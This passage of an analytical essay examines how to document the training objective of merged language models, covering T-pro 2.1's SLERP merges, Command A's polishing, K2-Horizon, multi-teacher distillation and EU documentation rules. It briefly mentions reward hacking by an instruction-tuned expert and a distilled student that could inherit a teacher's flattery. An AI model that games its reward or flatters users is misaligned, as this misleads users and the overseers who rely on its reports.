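| One SLERP merge of all three | 92.2 | 64.4 | 78.1 | 70.8 | 64.4 |
| One TIES merge of all three | 90.7 | 63.8 | 76.5 | 69.2 | 63.1 |
| Joint training from supervised start | 94.0 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 70.4 | 60.9 |
| Joint training from general expert | 94.7 | 70.5 | 78.6 | 72.1 | 65.3 |

The case against joint training is weaker here than the paper's abstract suggests. Both joint models beat the deployed merge at dialogue, and the one that started from the general expert scores at most 1.3 points below the merge on any test. That run had 1.7 times the budget of the others, but merging needed three runs, and the paper doesn't compare the two routes' total compute. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) also reports better results for joint reinforcement learning, which recovered most of the experts'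 gains in all eight comparisons.

T-Tech's practical reason is more convincing. Changing one reward in a joint run can require rebalancing all of them, while a merge needs one new expert and another search for coefficients.

Neither joint model beats the merge on all five scores, which is the most important result for the reconstruction. If one had, that would have suggested that the merge is Pareto-dominated.

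### Working out the coefficients

In the first merge, T-Tech combined the instruction and function-calling experts, using separate coefficients for the attention and feed-forward weights of each layer. It chose the attention coefficients from 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 and gave the feed-forward weights the complementary pattern, so some layers may take their attention weights entirely from one expert and their feed-forward weights entirely from the other. All other weights got 0.5. The second merge used 0.8 throughout, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that was the share of the general expert or of the model produced by the first merge.

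SLERP should be almost the same as a weighted average here. In *TRAIN4MERGE*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that estimated data mixtures from weights, measured how far reinforcement learning moved a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one run, the change had a length of 0.53, compared with 1,797 for the weights, so the weights turned by less than 0.02 degrees. T-Tech's runs were also short, at 100 to 200 steps with a small learning rate.

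If the first merge was roughly half and half, the general expert's final share is either 0.8, with 0.1 for each of the others, or 0.2, with 0.4 for each. On in-house dialogue, averaging the experts' scores with the first set of shares gives 69.3 and with the second 65.0. The merge scored 69.6, which is closer to the first. On instruction following, the averages are 78.0 and 79.9, and the merge scored 79.9, which matches the second. Because the two tests point to different shares, only the merge configuration can show which set was used.

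Because the merges are almost linear, two of T-Tech's other findings can also be read differently. Merging the experts in a different order lowered the average in-house score from 69.0 to 65.1 or 66.0. Tsymboi and colleagues attribute this to SLERP's dependence on order, but here order matters mainly because it changes which expert gets the unusual share. The single SLERP merge of all three experts also scored lower, though it could have reached nearly any fixed set of shares that two merges can. Its lower scores probably come from lacking separate coefficients for each layer, or from a search that missed the best shares.

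### The review entries

The training steps are straightforward to enter.

| Step | Stated loss or reward | Evidence | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | In Qwen's own documentation | None from T-Tech | Earlier losses, and any earlier merges |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Next-token loss on example answers, two passes | Training settings and data descriptions | Share of each kind of data |
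| General expert | Reward-model score with length penalty, β = 0.01, 150 steps | Formula, and tests on a smaller model | The length formula, and what the reward model favours |
| Instruction expert | Constraint checks with a quality correction, β = 0.001, 100 steps | Formula, and examples of reward hacking | Instructions that no program can check, such as tone |
| Function-calling expert | 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0, β = 0.001, 200 steps | Reward rule and data mixture | Quality of written replies, which this reward ignores |

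The two merges can share one entry, because no training took place between them and the intermediate model served no other purpose.

| Entry | The two merges in T-pro 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Parents and ancestor | The three experts, all from the supervised checkpoint |
| Formula | Two SLERP merges, in effect a weighted average whose coefficients vary by layer |
| Coefficients | Varied by layer in the first merge; 0.8 for an unstated parent in the second |
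| Who chose, and by what score | The developers, by grid search on validation data; number of candidates not stated |
| Verdict | Provisional: a weighted sum of the three rewards, with unknown weights |
| Evidence | No expert and no jointly trained model beats the merge on all five reported scores |
| Remaining uncertainty | The merged model's three rewards, the exact coefficients, and behaviour that the tests leave out |
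| Training that followed | None; T-Tech rejected the polish |

The verdict is provisional because the evidence consists of test scores, while Pareto dominance concerns the rewards themselves. T-Tech could settle much of this with little compute. It has the merged model, the experts and both joint models, so it could measure each model's three rewards, with their KL penalties, on the training prompts. If the joint model that started from the general expert came out ahead on all three, the verdict would change to "no weighted objective exists". If not, the next step would be the gradient test from the last section.

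A reviewer shouldn't fill in the missing weights from the recipe. The 0.8 can be read two ways, and the first-order rule for short fine-tuning would give the general reward 80% of the total under one reading and 20% under the other. The rule is also unreliable for GRPO because GRPO rescales the rewards.

The entry in the composite objective could read: "The developers trained one supervised checkpoint in three separate runs, each on a different reward, and averaged the resulting models' parameters. They chose the averaging coefficients by test score. The merged model scores about as well as models trained on all three rewards together. The evidence doesn't determine the rewards' relative weights in the objective."

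The write-up should also note that T-Tech chose the function-calling expert's data mixture and checkpoint by their scores on the BFCLv3 test, so the merged model's result on that test is weak evidence of general ability. On AceBench, which played no part in those choices, the deployed model scored 73.5, compared with 54.6 for Qwen3-32B. None of the tests in the paper's results tables measures refusal or flattery, so a reviewer who finds either in T-pro 2.1 can't tell from this record whether the merge strengthened it.

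The entry should also name the checkpoint, because outsiders who test T-Tech's public model are testing one that is similar to the deployed model but not identical. T-Tech made the public model with the same recipe but without its internal data, and it scores 66.8 on the in-house dialogue test instead of 69.6.

### Whether later training restores a full description

Many pipelines continue training after the merge, using a stated loss. Whether a reconstruction can treat the merge as only a starting point and leave it out of the objective depends partly on how long this later training lasts and partly on what its loss covers.

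Suppose a merge leaves a model with two weights, x and y, both at 2, and the next stage lowers ½(x − 3)² with a learning rate of 0.1. After five steps x is 2.41, so most of the distance to the new minimum remains. After 50 steps x is 2.995, and its starting value hardly matters. But y stays at 2 however long training runs, because the new loss doesn't depend on it. A language model has many directions in weight space like y. If the later data contains no harmful requests, for example, training on it may barely change the merged model's tendency to refuse them.

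A KL penalty that uses the merged model as its reference keeps the merge in the objective however long training lasts, because the formula for the best policy includes the reference model's probabilities. The reviewer can then state the stage's objective in full, but that objective includes the merged model, so the reviewer still has to explain where the model came from.

Cohere's Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model for business use, is a case of this kind. *Command A* (2025) describes two rounds of expert training, each followed by a linear merge of six experts: code, safety, document retrieval, mathematics, languages, and general long-context work. Cohere chose the coefficients by hand, guided by up to 500 measurements. It then polished the second merge in three ways:

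1. Supervised training on the best of four answers to each prompt, as ranked by a reward model.
2. Preference training on pairs of better and worse answers.
3. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, with extra terms that penalise distance from a reference policy and keep some of the supervised loss.

Cohere alternated between the second and third until people's preference for the model stopped rising.

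The polishing losses belong in the composite objective because polishing clearly changed the model. Human judges preferred the final model's answers to GPT-4o's 50.4% of the time on general prompts and 46.8% on code, up from 43.2% and 30.0% for an earlier merged checkpoint. Cohere also credits polishing with the largest effect on safe and helpful responses.

The merge belongs there too. Cohere found that merging lowered the experts' performance by only 1.8% on average, so the model already had most of what the experts had learned before polishing began. A few supervised steps, at a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than in the main stage, then brought many measurements up to or past the experts' level. So little training can't have taught the model six specialities from scratch. According to Cohere, it adjusted capabilities that the merge had combined but left slightly misaligned.

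Command A also shows how many merges a short description can leave out. Its overview names two, but later sections mention at least four more. These include averaging two or three runs of the code expert with different random seeds, repeating this after a second supervised stage, merging the reinforcement-learned code model back towards its parent, and averaging the multilingual expert over seeds.

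*K2-Horizon* describes a much longer stage after the merge. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi trained five reinforcement learning experts from its 375-billion-parameter model and merged them with two methods. For most weights, it averaged only the changes that several experts shared, as in the merge of three agents described earlier. For the attention weights and the sub-networks that process every token, it used ISO-Merger, from *ISO* (2026).

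ISO-Merger splits each weight matrix into directions and strengths (its singular vectors and singular values), keeps the ancestor's strengths and combines only the experts' changes of direction. It chooses coefficients so that, to first order, each expert's own change survives at full strength. For two experts whose changes τ₁ and τ₂ are equally long and have a cosine similarity of s, this means

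c₁ + s·c₂ = 1 and s·c₁ + c₂ = 1

so both coefficients are 1/(1 + s). They are 1 when the changes are unrelated and ½ when they are identical. A reviewer can state this criterion, but like RegMean's it preserves whatever the experts learned and doesn't mention their rewards.

The developers then fine-tuned the merged model on 330 billion tokens of example work, mostly produced by two other language models. This took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 days for all the reinforcement learning. The table shows the model's path through the pipeline.

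| Test | Before the experts | Merged | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 59.2 | 68.1 | 72.8 |
| Banking tasks (τ³-Banking) | 11.0 | 19.5 | 34.0 |
| Expert questions (HLE) | 15.9 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 37.8 | 46.1 | 70.2 |
| Avoiding made-up answers (AA-Omniscience) | 15.1 | 34.9 | 74.7 |

Fine-tuning added more than the experts and the merge together on every test except web research. The family's 36-billion-parameter model is a rough control. It went through similar fine-tuning without reinforcement learning or a merge of experts, and it scored 69.2 at avoiding made-up answers. The models differ in size and design, but this suggests that fine-tuning alone could produce most of that trait. The loss on the example data should therefore come before the five rewards in K2-Horizon's objective.

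That still doesn't show that fine-tuning erased the merge. Write m for the change from the starting model to the merged one, and d for the change from the starting model to the final one. The surviving share of the merge is

(d · m) / (m · m)

Suppose m is (2, 0, 0) and later training adds (−0.2, 3, 0). The later change is about 1.5 times as long as the merge's change, but the surviving share is still 0.9. K2-Horizon's released checkpoints cover every training stage, so an outsider could calculate this share. A high share would mean that the expert rewards need a full entry. If the share were low, that would be a good reason to shorten the entry, provided that the behaviours under review also changed during fine-tuning.

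### Replacing the merge with distillation

Some developers now combine experts by training instead of merging them. In on-policy distillation with several teachers, one student model answers each prompt, and the expert for that kind of prompt supplies its own probabilities for every token in the answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the expert's. *K2-Horizon*'s developers used this method for their smallest model, after merging two of its experts by task arithmetic.

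*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the loss for a student with two teachers, one for agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. It is the KL divergence of the student from the chosen teacher, averaged over tokens:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p log(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each possible next token. If the student gives two tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the loss is 0.51. With several teachers, the total is w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …, where each w is the share of training that goes to one teacher's prompts.

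Unlike merging, distillation gives a reviewer a loss that the developers actually lowered, with weights the reviewer can look up in the data mixture. But this loss rewards agreement with the teachers, so if the conversation teacher learned to flatter, the student lowers its loss by flattering too. The entry for the distillation step should therefore point to the entry for each teacher, and the teachers' own rewards should stay in the composite objective, marked as indirect.

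Distillation doesn't always remove the merge either. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes starting the student from a merge of the experts, because the student's predictions then overlap more with the experts', and using a frozen copy of that merge as an extra teacher. The merged weights are then both the starting point and part of the loss. In *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026), the student is a weighted sum of trainable weights and the frozen experts, and training adjusts the merge coefficients and the trainable weights together. A reviewer can record those coefficients as the result of a stated loss, which isn't possible when developers pick them by validation score.

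Huang and colleagues tested whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning produces better teachers for distillation. Starting from the same Qwen3.5-9B checkpoint, they trained one teacher of each kind in each of three fields: operating phone apps, solving geometry problems, and locating items on a screen. They chose versions with similar scores and distilled the three teachers of each kind into a student. The table gives percentages.

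| Model | Phone apps | Geometry | Screen items | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7 | 79.7 | 65.2 | 54.2 |
| Supervised teachers | 22.8 | 88.5 | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| Their student | 19.9 | 89.7 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| Reinforcement-learned teachers | 23.4 | 84.2 | 67.7 | 58.4 |
| Their student | 23.9 | 86.5 | 69.7 | 60.0 |

The student whose teachers were trained with reinforcement learning recovered 138% of its teachers' average gain, while the other student recovered 85%. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the reinforcement-learning teachers had gained less to begin with. The students' means differ by only 1.1 points, and that lead depends on the phone tasks, where the first student succeeded 84 times in 351 attempts and the other 70 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiments with one teacher at a time are more persuasive, because the reinforcement-learning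 teacher produced the better student in all three fields.

Huang and colleagues attribute the result to how far each teacher had moved from the shared checkpoint. The reinforcement-learned teachers had moved only 0.20 to 0.37 times as far as the supervised ones. On the phone tasks, they compared three teachers with nearly equal scores and found that closer teachers produced better students. Teachers at distances of 2.27, 1.77 and 0.53 produced students that scored 19.9%, 21.4% and 24.2%. Short task vectors also merge better, so the same experts may suit both methods.

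A reviewer should be cautious about treating the distillation loss as a complete explanation. When the geometry student learned from a single reinforcement-learned teacher, it reached 91.5%, while its teacher scored 84.2%. A student that matched its teacher exactly would get the same score, so something besides agreement with the teacher must account for the extra seven points, and a reviewer can't tell from the loss what it is.

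The study didn't compare distillation with averaging the same teachers' weights, but *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* made a similar comparison. Weight merging alone recovered 99.0% of the experts' gains for Qwen3-8B and 87.3% for Qwen3-1.7B. Developers of larger models may therefore keep merging, at least when their experts' fields overlap little.

### What documentation rules ask for

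The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, their key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a form for this documentation, in which providers give a general description of the training stages and their reasons for the main choices. The form has no separate entry for merges. A merge is arguably both a training method and a key design choice, so a careful provider would describe it. But a provider could also fill in every field, listing the loss of every stage, without mentioning the merge.

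Companies that modify someone else's model may not have to fill in the form. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, such a company generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A merge uses almost no compute, and T-Tech's supervised and reinforcement learning runs took about 6,000 processor-hours, a tiny fraction of what it takes to pre-train a 32-billion-parameter model. A European company that did the same would stay well below the threshold, however much the merge changed the model's behaviour.

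SR 11-7, the 2011 American bank guidance, called for banks to document overrides, where staff ignore or change a model's output, and to track how well the overrides perform. A merge similarly changes the result without changing the stated method, but it alters the model itself rather than individual outputs. SR 11-7 is no longer in force, and its replacement doesn't cover models like T-pro 2.1. A reviewer who receives a completed form under any of these rules should still ask the developers directly whether they merged anything.
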